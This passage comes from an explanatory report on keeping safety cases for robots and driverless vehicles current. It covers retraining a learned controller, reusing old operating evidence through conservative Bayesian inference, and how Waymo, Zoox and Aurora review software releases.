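| Operational scenarios | Reuse | The delivery job is the same |
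| Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | Not yet written | The vehicle never reached deployment |

Eight documents need no changes, and none of them contains a measurement of how the vehicle drives. Impact analysis saves the team from rewriting its requirements but does not reduce the amount of testing. The original plans called for 6,750 missions, which is manageable in a simulator but would take more than 23 days of continuous running on a physical robot if each mission lasted five minutes.

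The two test plans need revision because of the earlier failure, whatever the penalty. The training plan needs rechecking because the reward influences which states the vehicle explores, and so affects the data it learns from, as Imrie and colleagues note. A vehicle that learns early to keep well away from the obstacle will gather little experience beside it, and could then do worse in missions that start near it, which is the weakness the developers set out to fix.

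A "reuse" mark shows only that the change did no damage, so relying on it assumes that the original evidence was sound. The flawed check on the unsafe-zone limit, for example, carries over into the updated case. Murphy and colleagues make this assumption explicit, since their method starts from a case that was fully supported before the change.

Suppose the team then reruns the tests, this time with 500 missions near the obstacle, and counts 30 collisions. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 8%, so the vehicle now meets that requirement. But it reaches its goal in only 290 of 500 random missions, or 58%. The reviewer can accept the claim about collisions but has to reject the one about arrivals, so the developers go back to revising the reward.

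*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that a better average can hide failures in cases that the previous version solved. The old policy reached the goal in 304 of its 500 random verification missions. If a new one reached it in 310, it might have gained 46 missions and lost 40, and those 40 might all have a goal just behind an unsafe zone. The team can check by running both policies from identical starting positions and looking at the missions that only the old policy completed. It should keep those missions as a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that every later version has to repeat.

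### Why the effects of retraining spread

Engineers developed change impact analysis for handwritten software, where they can often show that a change affects only part of the program. If a programmer alters the function that reads the battery level, a tool can list the other functions that use it, and the rest of the program behaves as before. The assumption that a change has limited effects is much weaker for a neural network, because the same weights help produce the output for many different inputs.

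Retraining a controller to change its behaviour in one situation can also change its behaviour in others. The one-neuron controller from the discussion of proofs is a simple example. It sets a robot's speed to max(0, 0.5d − 1), where d is the distance to a wall. Suppose the developers want a gentler approach and retrain it on examples from 3 metres away, which lowers the 0.5 to 0.45. The speed at 3 metres falls from 0.5 to 0.35 metres per second, as intended. The speed at 6 metres also falls, from 2 to 1.7, although none of the new examples came from that distance. A large network has more capacity to confine such effects, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

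The effects of a change spread through the robot's control loop, because each changed action alters what the robot senses next. Training also usually begins with random weights and, for the delivery vehicle, random placements, so running it twice with the same settings can produce two policies that behave differently. The size of a change in the training settings is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour.

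*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends targeted regression tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system after changes to core behaviour. This is sensible for a software library or a cable, but a team can't know that retraining a controller has changed it only slightly until it has tested the controller widely. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise accept that the full impact of a change to a learned component may be hard to determine, and suggest a phased roll-out to learn more about it.

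Some claims survive retraining because they don't depend on the weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an update may need only local checks if the component still meets its contract. Changing a boundary between components may invalidate several downstream claims. The claim about a runtime monitor and fallback controller is the best protected. If the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the robot's physical limits are unchanged, engineers can mark that claim "reuse", but they still have to test how often the new policy triggers the fallback.

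Proofs about the network itself no longer apply when the weights change, but they can be quick to repeat. For example, verification tools took only seconds to prove that a simulated car keeps its distance.

### Tools for keeping a case current

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed research published from 2000 to 2020 on maintaining safety cases, and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches. Industry still maintained safety cases by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes. They quote an estimate that changing one line of code in an aircraft system costs about $1 million and takes a year, but the estimate comes from a company's website.

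Most of the 26 approaches also flagged evidence that the change had not invalidated. This is cautious, but engineers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking carefully. Fifteen identified only the parts of a case that a change affects directly and left people to trace the indirect effects. Only two estimated the size of the effect, and one of them worked only for hardware failure rates.

The most important gap for robots is in handling changes to the operating domain. Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that handled changed assumptions about the surroundings, so an engineer had to check every argument that relied on those assumptions. This finding may be slightly too harsh, since they also credit one platform, AMASS, with some support for updating component contracts in such cases.

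#### Queries over tagged arguments

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, using a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera system detects an obstacle. Moving the vehicle to another shop floor, with narrower corridors or different speeds, may invalidate its safety argument. They attach tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence and, where possible, write the evidence as a formula that a computer can evaluate.

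One claim in the example is that braking for an object that isn't there is a nuisance and not a danger. This holds only if whatever is following keeps at least its own braking distance. If the site requires a gap of 3 metres, a forklift following at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared has enough room, because it needs 2 metres to stop. If the factory buys forklifts that travel at 3 metres per second and brake at the same rate, they need 4.5 metres, and the formula for this condition becomes false. An engineer could find the formula by searching for the tag "rear-agent".

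Cheng and colleagues then sort changes by difficulty. If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer only updates the stored numbers. If some has failed, the team may be able to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite the argument. Tagging is the weak point, because a search will miss evidence that isn't tagged correctly. A missed claim is more dangerous than a false alarm. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps.

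#### Running the tools again

In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) study an automated parking system. They write the argument as a program in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Each claim in the program lists the files it depends on. The Evidential Tool Bus software runs the program and calls the testing and verification tools that supply the evidence.

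When someone edits the requirements, the software always repeats the steps that use them directly. It repeats later steps only if the earlier results change. If an engineer rewords a requirement and its formal version stays the same, the checks on the object detector, the planner and the steering don't need to run again.

This saves less work after retraining, because a new policy will almost always produce a different test log, so the later steps run again even if the collision rate has barely changed. Engineers also have to write and check the Datalog program by hand, which Sorokin and colleagues found manageable only for simple arguments.

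#### Markers for evidence that is still missing

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama and colleagues' study of a nuclear inspection robot, marks claims that can't yet be fully supported. A marker can identify the monitor that will supply the evidence, the lowest acceptable confidence, and the estimated cost of replacing the evidence. After a change, engineers would class each marked claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, then deal with the doubtful ones in an order based on cost and importance to safety.

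The existing part is a plug-in that runs the model checker PRISM whenever someone saves a file of formal properties, then rebuilds the corresponding part of the argument from the results. This prevents copying errors but not errors in the properties themselves, so the plug-in would still carry the faulty radiation formula into the case.

#### Confidence that follows operating data

A dynamic safety case changes while the robot is working. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* shows how this might work for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, to a claim. In this example, the indicator is the share of nearby cones that the software misses in each camera frame.

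The method divides opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

In tests before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief b = 0.956, disbelief d = 0.043 and uncertainty u = 0.001. Suppose a later window of 50 observations includes ten violations. Adding them to the earlier count would lower the expected success rate only from 95.6% to 95.3%, so a sudden miss rate of 20% would barely affect the estimate. The method therefore moves belief directly into disbelief when violations occur, and rebuilds belief gradually when there are none.

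The result reacts quickly, but it is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the software succeeds, and an assessor shouldn't read it as one. The monitor also gets the position of every cone from the simulator, so on a real road the car would need a map or another sensor to identify cones its detector had missed. A further question is how much weight to give data from earlier versions once the controller has changed.

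Changing a confidence figure cannot add a hazard that is missing from the case. Cârlan and colleagues found that earlier approaches to updating cases at runtime handled changes to certain settings, but not to hazards or requirements. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for AI systems in general that combines alert thresholds with claims comparing each version with the previous one. This comparison is useful only if the previous version was safe enough. The delivery vehicle's old policy failed verification, so matching it would not be evidence of safety.

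The table sets out how far each mechanism has got.

| Mechanism | Built | Only proposed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass marking (Murphy and colleagues) | A tool, tried on part of an infusion pump case | A general procedure for all argument templates | Nothing on time saved or accuracy in industrial use |
| Tagged arguments (Cheng and colleagues) | A prototype with a database and a display of the argument | Language software to reduce manual work | Nothing |
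| Evidential Tool Bus (Sorokin and colleagues) | A Datalog argument for automated parking, linked to a simulation testing tool | The other tools needed for a complete case | Nothing on time or cost saved |
| Deferred-evidence markers (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | The PRISM plug-in, with markers added by hand | The monitors and the analysis of later changes | Properties of the robot model, but nothing about maintaining the case |
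| Operating-data updates (the subjective logic method) | A monitor and update rule for a simulated cone detector | Updates from slower indicators, such as incident rates | Changes in confidence during simulated driving |

The most useful missing figure is how many affected claims each tracing tool fails to flag. A team could measure this by testing the tool on a change whose effects it knows, such as a past retraining that made one kind of mission fail, and checking whether the tool flags the claims that turned out to be false.

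## How much old operating evidence counts after a change

Suppose a robot has completed 1,000 missions without a failure, and its developers then retrain the controller or move the robot to another building. For a version that never changes, showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one mission in 1,000 takes 2,995 missions without a failure. After the change, the team needs 1,995 more if the old missions count in full, and all 2,995 if none of them count. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) call current practice "all-or-nothing" and object to both extremes, because full reuse can make people overconfident and starting again wastes expensive evidence.

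For learned components, Bloomfield and colleagues come close to the second answer. Their 2021 templates require the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. They think data from earlier versions of a learned component probably can't support such a claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough. They also warn against relying on a trend across versions, such as a falling rate of disengagements (when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car). Reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, and drivers may take over less often because they have come to trust the car.

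Counting the old missions only in part requires a rule for how much weight to give them. Researchers at City, University of London, and their collaborators have proposed one that uses conservative Bayesian inference.

### Taking the worst prior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the tests, and updates it with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. The choice of prior matters most when the tests produce no failures, because the data then do little to correct a bad prior.

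In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to make only a few statements that evidence can support, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". Many priors fit such a statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests, and reports that level of confidence.

For a single unchanged system, let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The claim is that the rate is no higher than p, which is less strict than ε. After n clean missions, the worst-case confidence in the claim is

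C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining probability on a rate just above p. Among robots that fail the claim, one with a rate just above p is the most likely to pass the tests.

With θ at 80%, ε at one in 10,000 and p at one in 1,000, the team needs about 1,730 clean missions for 95% confidence. The reduction from 2,995 comes entirely from the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a larger example, the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

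Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst prior, and therefore what counts as conservative, depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. The worst prior for a bound on the failure rate may be optimistic about the chance that the next 500 missions are free of failures. The method also assumes that the assessor's statements are true, so if the assessor's 80% is unjustified, the result is too.

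### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a driverless car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car and its software stay the same, and only the surroundings change. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and use three constraints:

- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000
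- 80% confidence that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 10,000
- 90% confidence that its summer failure rate is no higher than its winter rate

The no-worse-than-before assumption connects the old evidence to the new setting. In a hypothetical example used to support it, adverse scenarios, such as driving in rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

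Let a and b be the winter and summer failure rates. The chance of m clean winter scenarios and n clean summer ones is L = (1 − a)ᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ. The confidence that b is no higher than p is then

C = the smallest value of E[L · 1(b ≤ p)] / E[L],

where E is an average over the prior, 1(b ≤ p) equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the search covers every prior that satisfies the constraints.

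Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in a summer failure rate of at most one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

A prior with four possibilities shows why old evidence is worth so little:

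| Probability before testing | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios | Probability × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 88.7% | 0.621 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 | 30.1% | 0.030 |
| 10% | zero | just above 1 in 1,000 | 81.9% | 0.082 |
| 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0 |

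The claim is true in the first and last rows, so the confidence is 0.621 divided by the total of 0.733, or 84.7%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the third row, where the car is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer, which winter driving can never rule out.

This prior satisfies all three constraints, so the worst case can't be higher than 84.7%, and the published 89.9% is too high. The published starting figure is also too high, since the formula for a single system gives 82.7% without winter evidence. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, and an assessor should ask for both the proof and the code. The main conclusion still holds, because under the stated constraints 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, close to the published 120.

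The benefit peaks beyond the published range, at around 2,200 winter scenarios, which replace about 260 summer ones, and then shrinks. A car that failed once in 10,000 scenarios would probably have failed during a very long winter record, so a longer clean record increasingly favours the third row. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect earlier and called it "too good to be true".

The result depends heavily on the no-worse assumption. The next table shows how many clean summer scenarios the team needs for 95% confidence if the other constraints and the 1,000 clean winter scenarios stay the same. Without any winter evidence, the team needs about 1,730.

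| Confidence that summer is no worse | Summer scenarios needed | Summer scenarios saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 730 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 836 | 894 |
| 95% | 1,199 | 531 |
| 90% | 1,568 | 163 |
| 80% | 2,161 | none |

With complete certainty, the team can reuse all the old evidence, but a 5% doubt removes almost half its value. At 80% certainty, the team would do better to ignore the winter record and collect the 1,730 summer scenarios.

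The 90% in the example is a judgement. The shares of 14% and 9% support it if the car's failure rates in adverse and ordinary scenarios stay the same all year. If summer brings many more cyclists and the car handles cyclists badly, its failure rate could rise even though the weather has improved.

### Evidence from an earlier version

The no-worse assumption came from work on replacing software. Regulators already use informal versions of it. American rules let some medical devices reach the market by a simpler route if they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) formalized the assumption mathematically in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

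Their simplest result shows that the assumption gives little assurance by itself. Suppose the assessor knows the old system's failure rate p exactly and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure rate is then 1 − c(1 − p). With p at one in 1,000 and c at 90%, this is about 10%, because a new system that is worse might fail every time. Even a few tests without a failure would rule out that case, so the assumption becomes useful only when combined with some testing of the new version.

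Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This looks cautious but can give an optimistic answer. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10% of the time. If the same is true of the new one, 50 clean tests almost rule out the faulty version, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.05%. If instead the developers have partly fixed the fault, so that the faulty version fails only 2% of the time, the new system is better, but its fault is more likely to go undetected in 50 tests. The expected failure rate after 50 clean tests is then about 0.5%, ten times higher.

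Zhao and colleagues applied the no-worse assumption to a new version of a driverless car. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the comparison with human drivers at 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million.

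The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed. Before road testing, the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its strict target. The assessor has no such confidence in the new version and is only 80% confident that it is no worse than the old one. A developer who repeats the design checks for each version may therefore gain more than one who relies on the old mileage.

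### Enlarging a deployment in steps

Developers can also limit how much they claim at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how aircraft certification can work. A successful aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but the tests before certification may include only about 1,000, too few to predict a lifetime without catastrophic failure. However, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

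Let p now be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q its failure rate if it has some. The chance of n clean missions in a row is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 90% and a robot has completed 1,000 missions without a failure. For any number of further missions, an assessor can find the value of q that makes a failure most likely. With those values, the worst-case risk of at least one failure is about 0.4% over the next 100 missions, 2.6% over the next 1,000 and 7.3% over the next 10,000. A company willing to accept a 1% risk could run about 290 more missions before reviewing the evidence.

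Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call such a limit a "confidence horizon" and convert it into calendar time. A fleet running ten missions a day would reach 290 missions in 29 days, and a fleet twice as large would take half the time. The company can therefore control the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows. The paper contrasts cars sold to millions of people with small numbers of machines in protected places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory. Confidence should be easier to build for the crane because its task and surroundings are much simpler.

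The initial 90% probability of no dangerous faults still has to come from other evidence. Before any clean missions, the worst case in this calculation is a 10% chance of failure on the first mission, and people near the first robots bear that risk. For a learned controller, the 90% would be hard to defend unless it rested mainly on a verified monitor and fallback.

Retraining between stages means that the earlier clean missions belong to an older version of the policy. A company that releases a new policy every month and doubles its fleet each time can't treat the whole record as evidence for the newest policy unless it assumes, at every release, that the new policy is no worse than the one before.

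### What the operating records must contain

All these calculations use counts of successes and failures, but a log may not record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem for a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

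Distinguishing between the two kinds of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter enormously after one failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't distinguish between the two kinds needs around ten billion more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence. An assessor who does, and who assumes that each kind occurs at or above some tiny fixed rate, needs about ten trillion.

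Without that minimum rate, confidence falls to zero and never recovers. The constraints then permit a prior under which an adequate monitor's only errors are false alarms, so a single missed danger proves that the monitor is inadequate. The example is extreme, but it shows that a calculation can use the worst prior and still be too optimistic if the log leaves out something important. Salako and Muhammad show that when the kinds of failure are unknown, an assessor can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

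Recording the kind of failure may require a simulator. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The log must also include the software version, because results from before a significant update don't apply after it, and further training counts as a significant update.

When and where the evidence was gathered also matters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered assessors who doubt that successive runs are independent. Such assessors can eventually lose confidence as a failure-free record grows, because the record may reflect a long spell of easy conditions.

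### Is a retrained network probably no worse?

Littlewood and colleagues' assumption fits a bug fix that adds no new bug better than it fits retraining, whose effects are harder to confine. None of these papers shows how to justify a particular level of confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the one it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself to future work.

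The assumption also has to be specific to each claim. For example, tripling the simulated delivery vehicle's collision penalty gives some reason to expect no more collisions than before, but no reason to expect as many arrivals. The old evidence might then count a little towards the collision claim but not at all towards the arrival claim.

Running the old and new versions from identical starting positions doesn't help much in comparing how often they fail when failures are rare. If both complete 1,000 missions without a failure, each probably fails in fewer than 0.3% of missions, but the team still doesn't know which fails less. To find out, the team needs missions hard enough that both versions sometimes fail, and a reason to believe that the version that fails less in those missions also fails less in ordinary ones. A simulator is more useful for this comparison than for estimating a failure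 rate, because some of its errors affect both versions equally. But a version that has trained longer in the simulator may have learned to exploit its flaws.

The team can also feed the old sensor logs to the new policy. If a recorded mission went well and the new policy would have chosen exactly the same action at every step, that mission supports the new policy too. Once the actions differ, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. This is a serious limitation because the missions where the two policies differ matter most.

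The parts of the system that stay the same may provide a better argument for counting old evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety subsystem without machine learning may keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant while the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network may make mistakes unlike those the subsystem used to catch. The team would need to test the monitor and fallback with the new policy, especially in situations where that policy behaves differently from the old one.

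Finally, a developer could use its own record of past updates. If none of 29 comparable retrainings had made the controller worse, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such retrainings does. That would support the 90% in the winter example, where 1,000 old scenarios replace only about 160 new ones. Supporting 99% would take 299 such retrainings, each followed by enough operation to show whether the controller had become worse. Few developers are likely to have such a record, so Bloomfield and colleagues' advice not to rely on data from earlier versions remains sensible for most retrained networks.

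## How developers review each new version before release

In a release review, a developer decides whether a particular version may go into service for a particular use. The most detailed public accounts of these reviews come from companies that run driverless taxis. The United States has no federal performance standard for these cars, so their makers largely decide when they are safe enough, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes.

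According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a review before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They work for Waymo, so this is the company's own account, not an independent finding that the process works. They explain what Waymo measures but give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a pass.

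### Twelve criteria

Waymo's reviewers use twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups. The first group covers engineering work that must be complete. For system safety, engineers estimate how likely each cause of a hazard is and how bad the worst plausible result would be, then reduce any risk above a target. For cybersecurity, they consider how hard an attack would be and what damage it could do. For verification and validation, every requirement needs a measurable test, and someone assesses the risk of any requirement without a passing result.

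The second group contains six criteria about driving. Collision avoidance testing puts the car in conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver cutting across its path. Waymo compares the outcome of each scenario with that of a reference model, for example one of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, and each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. The other five criteria cover the predicted collision rate, improper stops and strandings, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations likely to cause serious injury. For serious injuries, reviewers also consider how often new dangerous scenarios turn up, because a steady supply suggests that many remain undiscovered.

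The last group deals with known problems and problems that appear in service. Engineers rate each escalated bug by its worst plausible consequence. A risk management programme tracks gaps between what the car should do and what it is likely to do. A field safety team monitors the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service.

New criteria usually start as background information, and Waymo may add them to the formal review once they have proved useful. Separate reviews check whether the company is ready to operate the service and respond to incidents.

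### Comparisons with people and with earlier releases

The nearest thing Waymo has to an overall score is the predicted collision rate, the number of collisions expected per million miles at each level of severity. To calculate it, analysts combine real collisions and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of what could have happened. A simulation might show whether the car would have crashed if a safety driver hadn't taken over.

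Developers then compare the prediction with a human collision rate, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Suppose people have five collisions per million miles on city streets and two on faster roads. If people do 30% of their driving on city streets, their average rate is 2.9. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving on city streets should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.4, which reflects the same mix of roads. If it has 3.5 collisions per million miles, it would look worse than people without the adjustment but better with it.

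A release with a lower predicted collision rate than human drivers may still be worse than the release it replaces. If the predicted rate rises from two collisions per million miles to three, it is still well below the human rate of 4.4, but something has gone wrong in development. Waymo's reviewers therefore look at the trend across releases and try to link it to particular engineering changes. They also consider how certain the difference between the car's rate and the human rate is, and how the car behaves in specific kinds of encounter.

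Some of the data come from earlier releases. Favarò and colleagues allow this if the earlier configuration is still relevant to the new one's behaviour, but they don't give a rule for deciding when it is. The same difficulty limits how much old mileage can count after retraining.

### Who decides, and what happens to the remaining risk

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way, so the final assessment is a judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others. One missed target seldom decides the outcome, but a single event can block a release and has done so.

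The decision passes through three levels:

1. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets, oversees the work, and writes and presents a report on the release.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets and later decides on the release.

Waymo's Safety Board approves both the release and the targets it is judged against. Waymo sets or reconfirms these targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. This protection is weaker because not every target is binding.

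The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, limit the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose reviewers expect 0.5 injuries per million miles but can't rule out a rate of 2. At the higher rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a month would have about eight injuries a month. If the first stage were limited to 200,000 miles, the expected number of injuries over that stage would be 0.4 at the same rate.

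A mileage limit reduces the number of people a bad release can hurt, but it doesn't make any single trip safer. A first stage without injuries wouldn't show that the lower estimate was right, because even at the higher rate there is about a two-in-three chance of no injuries in 200,000 miles. To find out whether the prediction was wrong, the monitoring team has to look at more common events, such as near misses.

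Favarò and colleagues say much less about how someone can object. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, and the process involves engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff. But the paper doesn't describe a veto for safety staff, a way to record dissent, or a procedure for handling disagreements between a method's owner and the committee. Waymo may have all of these, but a company that copied only the published process would have to add them.

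The process for recording residual risk, the risk left after safety measures, is clearer. Staff rate each problem by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. If the risk is still above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it, the problem becomes an "Escalated Issue". Someone has to review and approve each one, and the company tracks how many are open and whether they are overdue. A deadline keeps problems from being forgotten, though it could tempt a busy team to lower a rating instead of fixing the fault. Many problems just below the threshold could also add up to a substantial risk. The predicted collision rate should reflect that total, but only if the test data include the situations in which those problems occur.

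### Testing the process as well as the release

The assurance cases described so far each cover one version of a robot, and engineers revise them after every change. Waymo instead qualifies each release with its safety framework, which includes the methods, criteria and approval process, and uses its safety case to test whether that framework is sound. In simplified form, the safety case supports the claim that any release that properly passes the process is acceptably safe, and the release review shows that a particular release has passed.

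The safety case has a branch for each of the twelve criteria, with claims that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can measure it. For collision avoidance, a critic might ask whether the model driver is a high enough standard or whether the scenarios include the important conflicts.

Using the same framework for every release saves Waymo from writing a new argument for each update, but a flaw in it can affect them all. If the simulator models wet roads inaccurately, one version after another can pass the same faulty test. Waymo checks its predictions against data from cars in service, which may expose such a flaw, but only after the cars have been on the road.

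The people who test the framework should therefore not be the people who run it. At Waymo, certified safety experts who didn't develop or carry out the framework lead the team that writes the safety case. The owners of the methods check that the team has described their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe three checks in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*: whether the argument is credible, whether the evidence is credible, and whether the company has put into practice what the case describes. They published the approach partly to reduce concerns about confirmation bias, which Leveson had raised about safety cases in general.

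These arrangements separate reviewers from the people whose work they examine, but not from the company. An internal reviewer may notice a weakness in a test that the test's owner missed, and still feel the same pressure as everyone else to meet a launch date.

### Zoox's single risk figure

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a combined estimate of risk, which Waymo avoids. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, Zoox updates its safety case and carries out a "safety clearance". Engineers estimate how many miles the fleet will drive per collision, per injury and per death. These estimates combine the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise the cars. The results must meet targets that Zoox describes as significantly safer than a human driver.

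Engineers have to combine the risks by adding the collision rates, not the distances between collisions. Suppose the driving software causes one collision per million miles, vehicle faults cause one in ten million, and operations cause one in five million. The total is 1.3 collisions per million miles, or one every 770,000 miles. If a new procedure for the remote staff doubles the operations rate, the distance between collisions falls to about 670,000 miles. Reviewers can then see how a change outside the driving software affects the safety of the whole service.

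The total doesn't show how different the evidence is for software, brakes and human error, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues also saw in single confidence scores. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of this work, told Axios that she believed no other company added up all the risk. Zoox acknowledges that the total can't adequately cover rare emergencies, so the robotaxi also has to match or beat ordinary human drivers in a separate set of simulated emergencies. As the last step before new software is cleared for driverless use, people monitor it on public roads in converted test cars.

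Zoox's published account doesn't identify who grants clearance or can refuse it. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox also doesn't define "significantly safer" or disclose the fleet's current figure.

Hommes also said that three million miles of driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence may be justified for minor collisions, which are fairly common, but mileage alone can't justify it for deaths. Three million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one per million miles, which is roughly 90 times the rate for average American drivers.

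About three weeks before Zoox published its framework, it recalled all 105 of its robotaxis. The recall report, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers software in use since 23 April 2026 that might not detect heavy smoke. One car had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. If Zoox was already using the same clearance process in April, the software passed it. The total leaves out any hazard that nobody has put into the scenarios, however carefully engineers calculate the rest. The Next Web counted this as Zoox's fourth software recall in roughly 13 months. Recalls also depend on how readily a company finds and reports faults, so the count alone doesn't show that Zoox reviews its software less well than other companies.

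Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, organises the work around the claims in its safety case. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five claims support it: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, resilient, continuously improving and trustworthy. Aurora breaks these down further and makes a team responsible for producing the evidence for each resulting claim. Each team has an interest in showing that its own claim is true, so someone else needs to check the evidence.

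### How people review an assurance case

The standard for Goal Structuring Notation sets out four steps for reviewing an assurance case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise them:

1. Understand the argument by finding the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
2. Look for structural errors, such as circular arguments, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear purpose.
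3. Check that the case explains everything a reader needs, including the meaning of its terms.
4. Judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and look for defeaters.

Each step is harder than the one before, and the last matters most. For example, an argument based on the delivery vehicle's 500 random missions could pass the first three steps, but only the fourth would lead a reviewer to ask how many of those missions started beside the obstacle.

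Reviewers often run out of time before they can judge the argument. In an assurance case of several hundred pages, they may first have to work out what the argument is, a task that safety engineers call "industrial archaeology". Some reviewers end up commenting only on presentation. Authors make the problem worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

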